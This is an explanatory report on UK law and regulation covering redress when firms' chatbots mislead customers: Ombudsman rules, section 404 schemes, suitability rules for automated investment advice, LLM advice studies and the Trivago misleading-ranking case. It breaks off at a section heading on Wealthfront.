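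Section 138D of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (section 150 at the time of Ouseley's ruling) allows a private person to sue an authorised firm that causes her loss by breaking an FCA rule. Unlike a claim under the Misrepresentation Act, it does not require a statement that led her into a contract, so it could cover a wrong answer about how to claim on a policy. But the rules she can sue on are often narrower than the regulator's principles. When the FSA turned its principle on clear communication into an insurance rule that customers could enforce, it required only "reasonable steps". Ouseley held that the Ombudsman could apply the principle without that qualification, so an insurer that had tested its chatbot well might win in court and still lose before the Ombudsman.

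A past-business review can help people who never complain. Firms have to look for causes common to several complaints, and FSA guidance told them to consider compensating other customers affected by the same problem. One complaint about an empty house could therefore lead the insurer to the other 399 people who received the same answer. The sums need not be large. *The not-so-fine print* (Montgomery, 2026) describes a travel insurer whose wording did not make clear what counted as a 12-hour delay. After the FCA intervened using its powers over unfair contract terms, the insurer clarified the wording and paid £18,000 to customers whose claims it had wrongly refused.

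Under section 404 of the same Act, the FCA can require a group of firms to review their past business and pay redress. The FSA accepted in the BBA case that such a scheme could not be based on the Principles alone. Ouseley saw some sense in this, as firms would be paying many people who had not complained, so it was reasonable to limit redress to losses for which the firms were legally liable. A scheme for chatbot misstatements would therefore need a legal basis beyond the Principles, such as misrepresentation or a rule that customers can sue on.

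### The motor finance scheme

The FCA's current section 404 scheme concerns car loans. Lenders paid commission to car dealers, and many buyers did not know about it or how it affected what they paid. Ingham (2026), in *Car finance payouts pushed back to 2027 as legal challenges stall £9bn*, reports that the scheme covers 12.1 million agreements and puts its cost at about £9 billion, with an average payment of £829.

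Lenders challenged the car finance redress scheme as too generous, and a consumer group challenged it as inadequate. Their legal challenges have halted payments until at least 2027 (Jervis, *The wait for your car finance scandal compensation just got longer*). The Upper Tribunal then delayed the hearings so that expert witnesses could give evidence, and ordered the FCA to explain its calculations (Law360, *Tribunal Ruling On FCA Car Finance Redress Adds Uncertainty*). The hearing is now due to run from 16 February to 3 March 2027, and lenders do not have to pay before it ends (Wraight, 2026, *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended*).

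In the meantime, lenders may make early offers that match the scheme. *FCA backs early car finance offers that match scheme, with acceptance final* (Wraight, 2026) explains that a customer who accepts one gives up any further claim. That customer could lose out if the scheme becomes more generous. In late November, *£10 error could delay car finance scandal compensation for millions of drivers* (Jervis, 2026) reported a mistake in the FCA's calculation of a 17% reduction in interest rates, one of the figures used to work out payments. The mistake could leave some customers underpaid.

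A scheme of this size needs a formula, because lenders cannot reconstruct 12.1 million conversations in car showrooms. A formula might work for a chatbot that misquoted an exit fee, because the bank knows what it charged each customer. It would be much less useful for the woman with the burst pipe, whose loss depends on what happened to her house.

### Changes at the Ombudsman

The Financial Ombudsman Service changed some of its rules on 1 October 2026. Under *Modernising the Redress System* (2026), its ombudsmen apply the law, rules and standards that were relevant at the time of the event. The service regards this as a clarification, so it also covers existing complaints. A firm whose chatbot gave an answer in 2024 is therefore judged by what it should have done in 2024, even if much better testing is available now. The service had also proposed to stop considering "good industry practice",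 but kept it while Parliament debates the matter. This helps chatbot customers, because industry practice may be the most detailed standard available where the rules don't address an issue.

The same changes widened the grounds on which an ombudsman can dismiss a complaint without deciding its merits. An ombudsman can now dismiss a complaint if the firm has already dealt with the matter properly under a section 404 scheme, or in a review that met the regulator's standards. Redress exercises that firms lead themselves do not count, so a bank that reads its own chat logs and decides that a customer lost nothing cannot use this ground to have her complaint dismissed.

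Another ground covers complaints where the customer has suffered no financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience. The draft said "material" financial loss, but the service removed the word after respondents pointed out that a small sum can matter a lot to someone on a low income. This change is helpful because many losses from chatbot errors will be small.

The Ombudsman used to add interest of 8% a year to compensation in most cases, but for complaints that reach it from January 2026 it generally uses a lower rate, the average Bank of England base rate plus one percentage point. On a loss of £180 over two years, the old rate gave £28.80 in interest. If the base rate averaged 4%, the new rate would give £18.

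The Financial Services and Markets Bill would make a larger change. It had passed the House of Lords and reached committee stage in the Commons by 27 November 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). As Simmons & Simmons describe it, the Ombudsman would have to find that a firm acted fairly if FCA rules applied and the firm complied with them. If a rule was ambiguous, the Ombudsman would ask the FCA what it meant. The government wants to stop the Ombudsman acting as a "quasi-regulator". Lord Sikka, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] Debate*, objected that firms would win by ticking the right boxes.

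How far this would undo the 2011 ruling depends on what counts as a rule. Under Ouseley's ruling, the ombudsman could compensate a customer even where a broad principle conflicted with a specific rule that the firm had followed. The ombudsman would probably lose that freedom. But the FCA classes the broad principles as rules too in its handbook. If they count as rules for this purpose, an insurer whose chatbot misled a customer could not defend itself just by showing that its policy summary was correct. The law firm Osborne Clarke said in March 2026 that the interaction between the government's plans and the Consumer Duty was unresolved.

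### Ombudsman decisions about chat

It is unclear whether any ombudsman has yet published a decision about a wrong answer from a chatbot. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5878719*, a customer, Mr S, complained about live chat with human staff, but nobody had given him false information about a product. The insurer, UKI, admitted that some chats had ended too early because of a misunderstanding about restrictions on his contact with the company. It apologised and later limited him to email. An investigator at the Ombudsman thought UKI need do nothing more, but Mr S disagreed and the case went to an ombudsman.

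A case from the Channel Islands, which have a separate ombudsman (CIFO), is closer in substance, although it also involved a person rather than a chatbot. CIFO's *Insurance claim dispute over bicycle accident repairs* (2025) includes a case study in which a mortgage adviser gave a couple wrong information about what seems to have been an early repayment charge. CIFO upheld the complaint but decided that the compensation already offered was fair. It added that the couple should have checked the charge with their existing provider.

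That last point would carry less weight against a bank's own chatbot. The couple had one better source of information about the charge than the adviser, which was the lender that would impose it. A customer who asks her bank's chatbot about an exit fee is already asking the bank that would charge it.

### Redress for 40,000 chats

Suppose 40,000 customers each asked a bank's chatbot about the fee for leaving an account early. The chatbot got the fee wrong in 6% of the chats, so it misled 2,400 people. Of these, 55% relied on the answer and lost an average of £180 each. The bank therefore owes 1,320 customers a total of £237,600, before interest.

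"Relied" here means the customer would have stayed, or waited until the fee no longer applied, if she had known the truth. The other 1,080 customers never left, or would have left anyway, so the answer caused them no loss. The bank cannot tell from a chat log which group a customer belongs to. Its account records show who left and paid the fee, but not why.

The bank could ask each of them, or it could apply the presumption used for PPI and pay everyone who received a wrong answer and then paid the fee. If 200 customers would have left anyway, paying them as well would cost £36,000. Investigating all 1,520 people who left would almost certainly cost more, since it would exceed that sum once each case took more than about £24 of staff time.

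If the bank has not kept the logs, it knows which customers asked the chatbot about the fee but not what the chatbot told them, so it has to contact all 40,000. At £5 a customer, this costs £200,000, compared with £12,000 for the 2,400 it could have identified from the logs.

It will also pay many of the wrong people. Suppose only 30% of the customers who lost money reply, and 2% of the 37,600 who got a correct answer paid the fee and honestly misremember what the chatbot told them. The bank cannot tell the two groups apart, so it pays everyone who claims.

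| | With logs | Without logs |
|---|---|---|
| Customers to contact | 2,400 | 40,000 |
| Cost of contacting them | £12,000 | £200,000 |
| Customers compensated who had relied on a wrong answer | 1,320 | 396 |
| Compensation paid to them | £237,600 | £71,280 |
| Compensation paid to customers who got a correct answer | £0 | £135,360 |

Without logs, the bank pays £206,640 in compensation. That total is close to the right amount, but almost two-thirds of it goes to customers who got a correct answer, and 924 people who lost money get nothing. Dividing £237,600 equally among all 40,000 customers would be simpler, but each would get £5.94.

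The bank could instead refuse to pay customers who cannot prove what the chatbot told them. They would then bear most of the loss because the bank had failed to keep records. An ombudsman might well respond as Rivers did to Air Canada's missing evidence, and accept a customer's version of events if it was plausible.

### How far PPI is a good model

PPI was one type of product, and staff at different banks made many of the same mistakes when they sold it. The FSA could therefore list the common failings and tell firms to look for them. A generative chatbot's answers vary, so the fact that it misled one customer is very weak evidence that it misled another.

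PPI sales varied, though. After the banks went to court, the FSA said in a statement that a sale with a common failing did not automatically break the rules, and that firms still had to consider all the circumstances. Firms often had to do this years later, with only the customer's memory of the conversation to go on. A bank with complete chat transcripts can read exactly what each customer saw.

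The more serious difference is how often something went wrong. Firms paid redress in over 80% of PPI complaints where there was a policy, so it was usually right to assume that a customer had a good claim. If a bank assumed the same about everyone who had asked its chatbot about the exit fee, it would be wrong in about 97% of cases, because only 1,320 of the 40,000 lost money by relying on a wrong answer. Once the bank has found the 2,400 wrong answers in the transcripts, it can reasonably presume that the customers who received them and then paid the fee relied on them.

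Finding the wrong answers takes more than a keyword search, because a chatbot can word the same mistake in many ways. One customer might read that there was no fee, another that she could leave whenever she liked, and a third might get an accurate account of the notice period that left out the fee. The bank would probably use another AI model to sort the transcripts and have staff check a sample. If the search missed one wrong answer in ten, 132 customers who had relied on the chatbot would go without a total of £23,760.

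Even a complete and accurate transcript may not show who the customer was. Many firms let visitors use a chatbot without logging in, so someone who asked a bank's chatbot about an exit fee may have left no name or account number. The bank would know how it had misled her, but would have to advertise and hope she came forward, as the FCA did with PPI.

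## Suitability rules and automated investment advice

The wrong exit fee was an error of fact, so the bank could find it by checking its transcripts against its price list. Unsuitable investment advice is harder to spot, because every fact in it may be correct. Firms offering automated advice faced this problem well before generative chatbots, under rules that require recommendations to suit the customer.

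### When an answer becomes a personal recommendation

The suitability rules apply when a firm makes a personal recommendation. Broadly, a firm does this when it recommends that someone buy, sell or keep a particular investment, and either presents this as suitable for that person or takes their circumstances into account. For example, "You won't need this money until you're 70, so put £10,000 into our global share fund" is a personal recommendation, while "Shares have usually beaten cash over 20 years" is information.

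A chatbot can recommend an investment without using the word "recommend". If it lists three funds and adds that only one would suit someone with the customer's plans, it has in effect recommended that fund, and a disclaimer that "this is not advice" is unlikely to change this. Telling a customer to leave her money where it is can also count as a recommendation. Under the FCA's *COBS 9A Suitability (MiFID and insurance-based investment products provisions)*, a chapter of its Conduct of Business Sourcebook (COBS), firms should assess suitability when they recommend holding an investment as well as buying or selling one.

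### What a firm has to find out

COBS 9A applies to advice on shares, funds and some insurance products that contain investments. COBS 9 applies to most other investment advice, including advice on personal pensions. Much of COBS 9A comes from MiFID II, the EU directive on investment services. The main duty in COBS 9A is almost identical to the one in Article 25(2) of the directive, in *Authorisation and operating conditions for investment firms*. Before it recommends anything, the firm must find out about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation and objectives.

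Knowledge and experience include the kinds of investment the client has used, how often she has traded, and her education and job. Her financial situation covers her income, assets, regular commitments and capacity for loss, which is how much she could lose without serious harm to her finances. The rules treat risk tolerance, or how much risk she is willing to take, separately as one of her objectives. For example, a retired man may be willing to take large risks with his only savings even though he can't afford to lose them.

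The firm must also take reasonable steps to make sure the information is reliable. It must look out for obvious inaccuracies and ask questions that clients are likely to understand. If it does not get the necessary information, or if none of its products is suitable, it must not make a recommendation.

Before the client acts on the advice, the firm normally has to give her a suitability report explaining how the advice fits her objectives, experience, attitude to risk and capacity for loss. The firm must keep the report and a record of what it recommended and when. A firm that advises through an automated system "remains responsible for the suitability assessment".

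A lighter test, called appropriateness, applies to some sales without advice, mainly of complex products that clients choose themselves. Under the FCA's *COBS 10A.2 Assessing appropriateness*, the firm has to ask only about the client's knowledge and experience. If the product looks inappropriate, the firm must warn the client, who can usually still buy it. A former options trader might therefore pass the test for a product that could wipe out his only savings, although no adviser could properly recommend it to him.

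### The FCA's 2018 review of automated advice

The FCA carried out two reviews of automated services and described the results on its web page *Automated investment services*, updated on 21 May 2018, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2018). One review looked at seven firms that managed clients' investments online and together made up over half of that market at the time. The other looked at three firms that gave one-off advice without a human adviser. The FCA compared the firms' services with the suitability rules and its own and European guidance.

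Many of the firms that managed investments did not properly assess clients' knowledge, objectives or capacity for loss. Some asked nothing about knowledge and experience because they thought their service suited everyone. The firms that gave one-off advice tended to rely on assumptions about clients, and some failed to ask enough about debts and other outgoings. A client with £5,000 to invest and £5,000 of credit card debt would usually be better off repaying the debt, but a firm that never asked about debt could not know to recommend this.

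Disclosures were also poor. Most of the seven investment managers described their services or fees unclearly, and some did not make clear whether they were giving advice. Some compared their fees with those of cheaper or more expensive rivals without explaining that those rivals offered a different kind of service.

Other failings occurred after clients had answered the questions. Some clients could ignore the automated advice and buy something else without any warning, so it was unclear whether the firm had advised that purchase. Human advisers sometimes stepped in without recording what they had done. Several firms relied on vulnerable clients to identify themselves as vulnerable.

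The FCA sent feedback letters, and many of the firms made significant changes. The regulator did not name the firms, whereas American regulators have since fined Wealthfront and Schwab over misleading automated services. The web page gives no figures for customers' losses and mostly uses words like "some" and "many" instead of counts. It is good evidence of the mistakes automated advisers made early on, but it cannot show how many customers received bad advice.

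The FCA judged the ten firms against COBS 9, but the rules have since changed. Firms doing MiFID business have had to follow COBS 9A since January 2018, and the Consumer Duty now also applies. COBS 9A requires a firm to make sure that its risk-profiling tools are fit for purpose and to deal with their limitations.

The services that the FCA reviewed generally took clients through a fixed set of questions, so a reviewer could see from the questionnaire that it didn't cover debt. But a generative chatbot might ask one client about debt and not the next. The firm would have to read a good sample of transcripts to find that fault.

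### European guidance on robo-advice and AI

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates financial regulators in the EU, addressed automated advice, or robo-advice, in its May 2018 suitability guidelines. It told firms to explain how far humans were involved and to design online questionnaires that dealt with inconsistent answers. It also expected them to test their algorithms and be able to suspend the advice if they found an error. ESMA revised the guidelines in 2022, mainly to cover clients' preferences about sustainable investment. COBS 9A still refers to the 2018 version.

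ESMA's May 2024 statement on AI in retail investment services created no new duties. It said that MiFID II applies in full when a firm uses AI, that the firm must still act in the client's best interests, and that its management remains responsible for decisions made with AI tools. The statement also covered staff who use outside tools such as ChatGPT without their managers' knowledge. If an adviser pastes a client's details into a chatbot and passes on the reply, the firm is therefore responsible for that recommendation, even if it never approved the tool.

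### Targeted support

Until 2026, a UK pension provider could offer little between general information and full advice. If it told a customer which option would probably suit someone like him, it risked making a personal recommendation. Targeted support is meant to fill this gap. *PS25/22* reports that the FCA's board confirmed the rules on 26 February 2026. They took effect on 6 April. Baxter, in *FCA's targeted support rules set to take effect from April 2026*, reported an estimate that at least 18 million people would use the service within a decade.

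Under the FCA's *COBS 9B Targeted support*, a firm first defines a "consumer segment", a group of customers who share a financial need or objective and, where relevant, certain characteristics. It then writes one ready-made suggestion for the segment, and must have reasonable grounds to think that the suggestion suits people in it. The firm checks that each customer has all the characteristics required for the segment and none that would exclude them.

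The suggestion is not a personal recommendation under the FCA's definition, and neither COBS 9 nor COBS 9A applies to it. Firms still have a broader duty to take reasonable care over the suitability of advice. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, firms assess suitability at the level of the segment, and the appropriateness test does not apply.

The firm has to define its groups in enough detail to judge what suits them, but not so much that the service looks like individual advice. The FCA's March 2026 guidance, *Targeted support*, contrasts customers who hold more cash than they need for emergencies with customers who want an income from a pension. Firms will usually need more characteristics, or more detailed ones, to find a suitable suggestion for the pension group. If a firm can't do this without examining a customer's whole situation, targeted support is probably the wrong service.

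The FCA criticised firms' assumptions about clients in 2018, but firms may make them only if they are reasonable and rest on evidence about people in the group. Any fact that could make the suggestion unsuitable must be one of the group's characteristics, so the firm has to check it. For example, a firm could not assume that a customer had no expensive debts if such debts would make investing a bad idea.

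In a joint statement reported by International Adviser, the FCA and the Ombudsman said a firm must not give a customer a suggestion if it knows, or ought to know, of information indicating that the suggestion may be unsuitable for them. The firm need only search information that ought to be readily accessible to the part of the business giving the support, not everything it holds.

The new rules would not help the insurer in the burst-pipe example. COBS 9B covers investments and pensions, and a firm that offers targeted support on general insurance has to follow the rules for insurance advice.

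### Three answers about a £120,000 pension

Suppose a 62-year-old man asks his pension provider's chatbot what to do with his £120,000 pension pot. He has stopped work and will receive the State Pension at 67.

An informational answer might tell him that he can normally take a quarter of the pot, £30,000, free of tax. He can leave the rest invested and draw an income from it, use it to buy an annuity (a guaranteed income, usually for life), take it as cash, or combine these. The chatbot could add that withdrawals above the tax-free amount count as taxable income, and direct him to MoneyHelper, the free public guidance service.

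To give a group-based answer, the provider might define a group of customers in their early sixties who have stopped work, have between £75,000 and £150,000, and want to draw on their pension slowly. It might exclude anyone with expensive debts or a serious illness. After checking that the man fits, the chatbot suggests that he keep the money in the provider's retirement fund and withdraw no more than 5% a year, which is £6,000. It must tell him that this is "Targeted Support", that the provider designed the suggestion for a group, and which characteristics the provider used. It must also make clear that it has not considered all his circumstances.

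The chatbot would need to ask many more questions to give a personal answer. Suppose it learns that his wife's salary covers their bills until he is 67, that they have few other savings, that a large loss would worry him, and that their roof needs £10,000 of repairs. It recommends that he take £10,000 of his tax-free cash for the roof and move the other £110,000 into a named cautious fund.

| Answer | What the provider considers | Main duties |
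|---|---|---|
| Information | What customers with this question generally need to know | Clear, fair and not misleading communication; the Consumer Duty |
| Targeted support | Whether he fits the group, and anything it knows that makes the suggestion unsuitable for him | Permission to give targeted support; COBS 9B; reasonable care over suitability; disclosure of the limits; the Consumer Duty |
| Personal recommendation | His knowledge and experience, finances, capacity for loss and objectives | Permission to advise; COBS 9; a suitability report and records; the Consumer Duty |

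A general-purpose chatbot could write all three answers, though its developer would normally owe him none of these duties.

Targeted support does not allow some suggestions. The chatbot could suggest that he consider an annuity with certain features, but it could not name one or give a quote. It would have to send him to MoneyHelper's comparison service and end the targeted support there. If he mentioned two old workplace pensions, it could not suggest combining them with this one, because the FCA thinks that decision needs a more individual assessment.

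Now suppose the man has told the chatbot only that he has stopped work and hates the thought of his pension losing money. It replies that he could take the whole pot in cash today, since he dislikes investment risk. Cash in the bank will not fall with the stock market. The first £30,000 would be tax-free, and he would owe £23,432 on the other £90,000. He can start the withdrawal by pressing a button.

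Every sentence is true, and the tax figure is correct for someone in England with no other income in 2026–27. But if he took the £90,000 over five tax years, at £18,000 a year, he would pay £1,086 a year, or £5,430 in total, assuming tax rates and thresholds stayed the same. The suggestion would cost him £18,002 in extra tax and leave the money exposed to inflation. He could get most of the safety he wants by holding cash inside the pension.

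The insurer could have caught the burst-pipe error by comparing the chatbot's answer with the policy, but no document contradicts this answer. It is unsuitable because the chatbot left out a comparison and didn't ask certain questions. The provider might argue that "could" only described an option. That would be more convincing if the chatbot had listed the other options and had not given his dislike of risk as the reason for this one.

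### Do models fit their advice to the client?

Advice cannot be suitable if it ignores what the client has said. Language models respond to clients' circumstances, though some details affect their advice far more than others. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Fieberg and colleagues in which 32 models advised 64 imaginary investors and responded appropriately to their stated risk tolerance.

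Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, tested three older models differently, by asking each to fill in a risk questionnaire as if it were an investor. GPT-4o's average risk score was 29.9 when it answered as a person in their twenties and 19.9 as one in their fifties. It was 13.2 as a person with below-average wealth and 29.6 as one with above-average wealth. This shows that the models associated age and wealth with risk, but it doesn't show that they would give each client good advice.

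Ross and Lo looked more closely at what drives the advice. They created 1,000 artificial clients whose age, income, savings, debts and other details varied almost independently and asked four OpenAI models to divide each client's money among 20 products. They then fitted a simpler statistical model to predict those choices and measured how much each detail contributed to the predictions.

Stated risk tolerance accounted for most of the predictive weight for the amount in shares, with 88% for GPT-4o, 69% for GPT-5.4 Nano, 55% for GPT-5.4 and 54% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Income had little weight. Making the models search the web reduced the weight on risk tolerance in three of the four, but raised it to 63% in GPT-5.4 Mini. Ross and Lo object that suitability depends on a client's capacity for risk as well as her willingness to take it, and that the models' allocations depended almost entirely on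 willingness.

A high weight on risk tolerance does not prove that any one portfolio was unsuitable. Ross and Lo did not define a correct answer for each client, and Fieberg and colleagues thought it broadly right for models to follow stated risk tolerance. Relying heavily on it becomes a problem if the client's stated risk tolerance is unreliable.

*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this using an American survey that asked the same people about their willingness to take risk in 2007 and again in 2009. Among 3,712 households, 41% gave a different answer the second time. For 800 of these households, the researchers asked seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, what share of each household's savings should be in stocks. Each model saw every household twice, with the same age, income and wealth, and only the risk answer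 changed.

The recommended share in stocks shifted by an average of 10 to 16 percentage points across all 800 households, depending on the model. Among households that had changed their answer, the average shift was 24 to 35 points. Repeating an identical prompt moved the recommendation by no more than 4.2 points on average. For the man with £120,000, a 30-point change caused by ticking a different box would mean moving £36,000 into or out of the stock market.

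Some movement is reasonable, and Bakshi and colleagues used a formula from test theory to estimate how much. The correlation between the two answers, ρ, was 0.47, and facts such as age and wealth explained 21% of the variation in the first answer (R² = 0.21). The weight that an adviser should give to the part of the answer those facts don't explain is λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²), or 0.26 / 0.79, which is about a third. When the answer moves by one level, the adviser's estimate of the client's true attitude should move by about a third of a level. The models moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far.

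That estimate is less certain than the raw changes. It treats differences between the two answers as noise, although the 2008 financial crisis probably changed some people's attitudes. It also depends on the researchers having correctly measured how each model would respond to a perfectly reliable answer. If the survey answers were much more reliable (ρ = 0.8), the excess would fall to between 1.1 and 1.5 times.

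The models' advice did vary with age. When Bakshi and colleagues gave 100 other households the highest risk score, the models recommended putting about 85% of savings in stocks for people under 40 and 55% for people aged 60 or over. Wealth seems to have mattered less. In the advice from Mistral Large 4, age accounted for a spread of 8 points between clients, and financial assets for only 3. At the lowest risk score, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of the 100 households, whatever their age or wealth.

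Human advisers are not a perfect standard either. Bakshi and colleagues cite research showing that advisers often give similar portfolios to very different clients. They also cite Rumpf and colleagues, who found that a language model responded to stated risk tolerance about three times as strongly as human advisers.

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) report more favourable evidence in *AI Financial Advice*. They asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for advice, gave these to GPT-5.2, and simulated people following its advice throughout their lives. Nearly all the simulated people held diversified share funds, reduced the proportion in shares after 45, and had more than $10,000 in savings by 30. Following the advice would bring most respondents' behaviour closer to standard economic theory.

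The model adjusted less well to events. It advised sharp cuts in spending after a job loss, even for people with enough savings to avoid them. It also recommended more in shares to men than to women. When Choukhmane and colleagues added "I am a man" or a similar label to otherwise identical requests, the label alone explained about a third of the difference. This effect would be hard to justify in a suitability assessment, since the label gives almost no information about a client's finances, experience or goals.

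Both results can be true, because advice can improve the finances of most people who follow it and still be unsuitable for a particular client. The suitability rules require advice to suit each client. None of these researchers tested a pension provider's own chatbot, which might ask more questions or offer fewer investments.

Asking clients about a changed answer seems to help a great deal. In a scripted test with 200 households, Bakshi and colleagues moved the client's risk answer by one level, which changed the recommended share in stocks by 33.5 percentage points on average. When the adviser asked about the change and the client said it was a mistake, the difference fell to 1.9 points. When the client said the change was deliberate, the models still followed it. Real clients may give vaguer replies than the scripted ones.

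Warning the models that clients' answers about risk are unreliable worked less well. It made the advice more consistent, but raised the average share in stocks from 4% to 22% for clients who had refused to take any financial risk. An adviser would struggle to justify that increase honestly in a suitability report.

### When a conversation drifts into advice

A serious objection to applying these rules to generative chatbots is that a conversation can turn into regulated advice without anyone intending it. Suppose the pension provider wants its chatbot to give only information. The 62-year-old asks about tax-free cash and gets a general answer. Ten minutes later he mentions that he has stopped work, then that he sleeps badly when markets fall, and finally he asks whether he should take it all. The chatbot can still use his earlier messages, so it begins its reply with "Given what you've told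 me" and may end up giving him advice based on his circumstances.

Nobody at the provider chose to give advice, and the provider may not have permission to give it. The customer may not notice when the chatbot starts giving advice. Whether the chatbot made a personal recommendation depends on what it told the customer, so the provider's intentions are unlikely to be much of a defence.

The provider could restrict the chatbot to approved answers about tax and the available options, and have it refuse any question about what a customer should do. This is the safest course for a firm without permission to advise, but it leaves the man with the same general information he could have found on a website. The provider would also have to ban more than the words "I recommend", because "most people in your position take the cash" can have the same effect.

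Another response is to detect the drift and hand the customer over to a person or to targeted support. The rules for targeted support deal with a similar problem, where a customer volunteers a fact that the firm did not ask for. The firm can continue if it is reasonably satisfied that its suggestion is still suitable. Otherwise it can ask more questions, try to match the customer to a different group, or stop. If it stops, it should consider what other help it could offer.

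Detection has to work before the customer sees the answer, and it will miss some cases. Suppose 2% of 100,000 conversations turn into requests for personal advice, and the provider's software catches 95% of them but also flags 3% of the others. It would correctly hand over 1,900 customers and unnecessarily interrupt 2,940. The 100 it missed might receive advice that nobody had checked. The provider could catch more of them by making the software more sensitive, but this would also interrupt more customers unnecessarily.

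The third possibility is to accept the advice duties and build the service around them. The chatbot would ask about debts, savings, experience and goals before recommending anything, and would query inconsistent answers. This would remove the problem of drift, since the firm would already be treating the conversation as advice. It would also be expensive, and the FCA's 2018 findings suggest that firms struggle to do this even with fixed questionnaires.

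The suitability report may be the hardest part to automate. A language model can write a fluent explanation that mentions the man's age, his wife's salary and his small savings, even if the recommendation depended almost entirely on his stated risk tolerance. Ross and Lo warn that such advice only appears personal. The provider could check by rerunning the case with one fact changed. If the report gives his small savings as a reason for choosing the cautious fund, but the chatbot recommends the same fund when he has £500,000 in the bank, his savings were probably not the reason.

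## Trivago, Wealthfront and Schwab: penalties for misleading automated services

A suitability report that gives the wrong reason for a recommendation misdescribes the system that produced it. Regulators in Australia and the United States have already penalised firms for misleading consumers about how their automated services worked. Trivago compared hotel prices, while Wealthfront and Charles Schwab ran robo-advisers that managed clients' investments. None of these cases concerned a chatbot, and people at each firm wrote the misleading statements.

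### How Trivago ranked hotel offers

Trivago promised in Australian television advertisements to help viewers find "the ideal hotel for the best price". Its website listed several booking sites' prices for each hotel and displayed one in large green type. Booking sites paid Trivago a fee whenever a user clicked on their offer, even if the user booked nothing.

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Trivago. The Federal Court of Australia's judgment, *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), explains how the algorithm picked the green offer. The algorithm removed offers whose fee per click was below a minimum, scored the rest mostly on the room price and the fee, and put the highest-scoring offer in green. It ignored free breakfast, free cancellation and anything else about the room.

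Each side called a computer science expert, and both experts had data from three dates and four cities. The ACCC's expert, Bajanov, did not at first have the weights that Trivago used, so he reconstructed the score from the data and found that room price influenced it most. But only the offer with the highest score appeared in green, so Bajanov also trained a machine-learning model to predict which offer that would be. In that model, the fee had 53% to 59% of the importance and the room price only about 1%.

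Trivago's expert, Professor Parkes, thought this result was misleading. He compared it to renting an apartment in his neighbourhood. If all the landlords charge about the same, natural light will seem to matter more than rent, but only because nobody would visit an overpriced apartment. Parkes used Trivago's actual weights and tested what happened when he changed an offer's price or fee. By his method, price accounted for 46% to 60% of the importance and the fee for 34% to 45%.

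Bajanov had explained which offers won on those three dates, and Parkes had explained what would make a different offer win. Justice Moshinsky did not have to choose between them because the fee was very significant on either account.

Both methods could help with a chatbot that recommends products. A regulator could search the logs for whatever best predicts the recommendations, such as the commission on each product. It could also ask the chatbot a question, change one fact and ask again. This second test would take more work than it did for Trivago, because a generative chatbot's answers to the same question vary.

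The experts agreed that the green offer was not the cheapest in 66.8% of listings. The green price was within 1% of the lowest price in 63.1% of listings, and more than 10% above it in 11.3%. When the green offer was not the cheapest, its fee was higher than the cheapest offer's fee 95.9% of the time. These percentages include offers that Trivago had filtered out and never showed to users.

### Misleading conduct without carelessness

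Air Canada lost partly because it had not taken reasonable care, but the ACCC did not have to prove carelessness. Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law bans misleading or deceptive conduct in trade, and the test is objective. A judge asks what the firm's conduct conveyed to ordinary or reasonable members of its audience, and whether this was likely to lead them into error. The firm's intentions and how carefully it checked are irrelevant, and the regulator does not have to show that anyone was actually deceived.

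The law takes this approach because its purpose is to protect people's decisions. A traveller who pays too much because of a false "best price" claim is in the same position whether Trivago lied, made a careless mistake or had tested its website thoroughly.

Trivago admitted that its claim to find the cheapest rates was misleading, but it contested most of the rest of the case. It argued that the fee was a sign of quality, since a booking site might pay more for clicks if its offer was good enough to turn them into bookings. Moshinsky gave this very little weight because Trivago's economist had not checked it against any data. He also refused to accept Trivago's description of a score for booking sites' web pages that affected the ranking, because Trivago had called none of its staff to prove how the score worked. Air Canada similarly gave no information about its chatbot, and the lack of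 evidence hurt both firms.

Trivago had disclosed the fees, but not prominently. From October 2017, users who hovered over a small information button could read that payments from booking sites affected the ranking. Few people looked beyond the green offer. Between December 2016 and early January 2018, users clicked on a green offer in about 20 million sessions, while the full list of other deals appeared in only 4.7 million. A qualification has to be prominent enough to stop the main claim from misleading. By that standard, a line of grey text saying "AI can make mistakes" would do little to correct a chatbot's confident answer about a burst pipe.

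Three appeal judges dismissed Trivago's challenge in November 2020, as reported in the ACCC's *Trivago loses appeal after misleading consumers over hotel ads*.

### The A$44.7 million penalty

In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), Justice Moshinsky of the Federal Court of Australia set the penalty at A$44.7 million. The Commission had asked for at least A$90 million, and Trivago had proposed no more than A$15 million. He imposed A$30.6 million for the first 17 months, when the television advertisements were running, and A$7.1 million, A$2.1 million and A$4.9 million for three later periods.

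Users had clicked about 57 million times on green offers that were not the cheapest. The two sides estimated that the resulting bookings cost consumers A$36,985,090 more than the cheapest offers would have. (The figures for the four periods add up to A$22,203 less, and the judgment does not explain the difference.) Allowing for refunds on cancelled bookings reduced the estimate to about A$30 million.

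The loss to each person was so small that hardly anyone would sue over it. On the partner sites that gave Trivago booking data, 2.96% of clicks led to a booking. If that rate held for all 57 million clicks, there were about 1.7 million bookings, and customers overpaid by an average of roughly A$22 each.

Trivago earned at least A$53 million more in fees than it would have if those users had clicked on the cheapest offers. It argued that its profit on that sum was only about A$1.7 million. Moshinsky considered both figures relevant. The penalty was 26 times the profit Trivago admitted to, but less than the extra fees.

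Intention can affect the size of a penalty even where it is irrelevant to liability. Moshinsky found that Trivago had designed its algorithm and website deliberately, meaning that it had not done so by accident. He did not decide whether anyone there knew they were misleading people, and doubted there was enough evidence to say.

An insurer whose chatbot invents an answer about empty houses would probably still have misled its customer, but a court would have much less reason to impose a heavy penalty than in Trivago's case. Trivago's misleading rankings came from its business model, while the insurer gains little from the error and may have tried hard to prevent it.

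### Wealthfront's promise about wash sales

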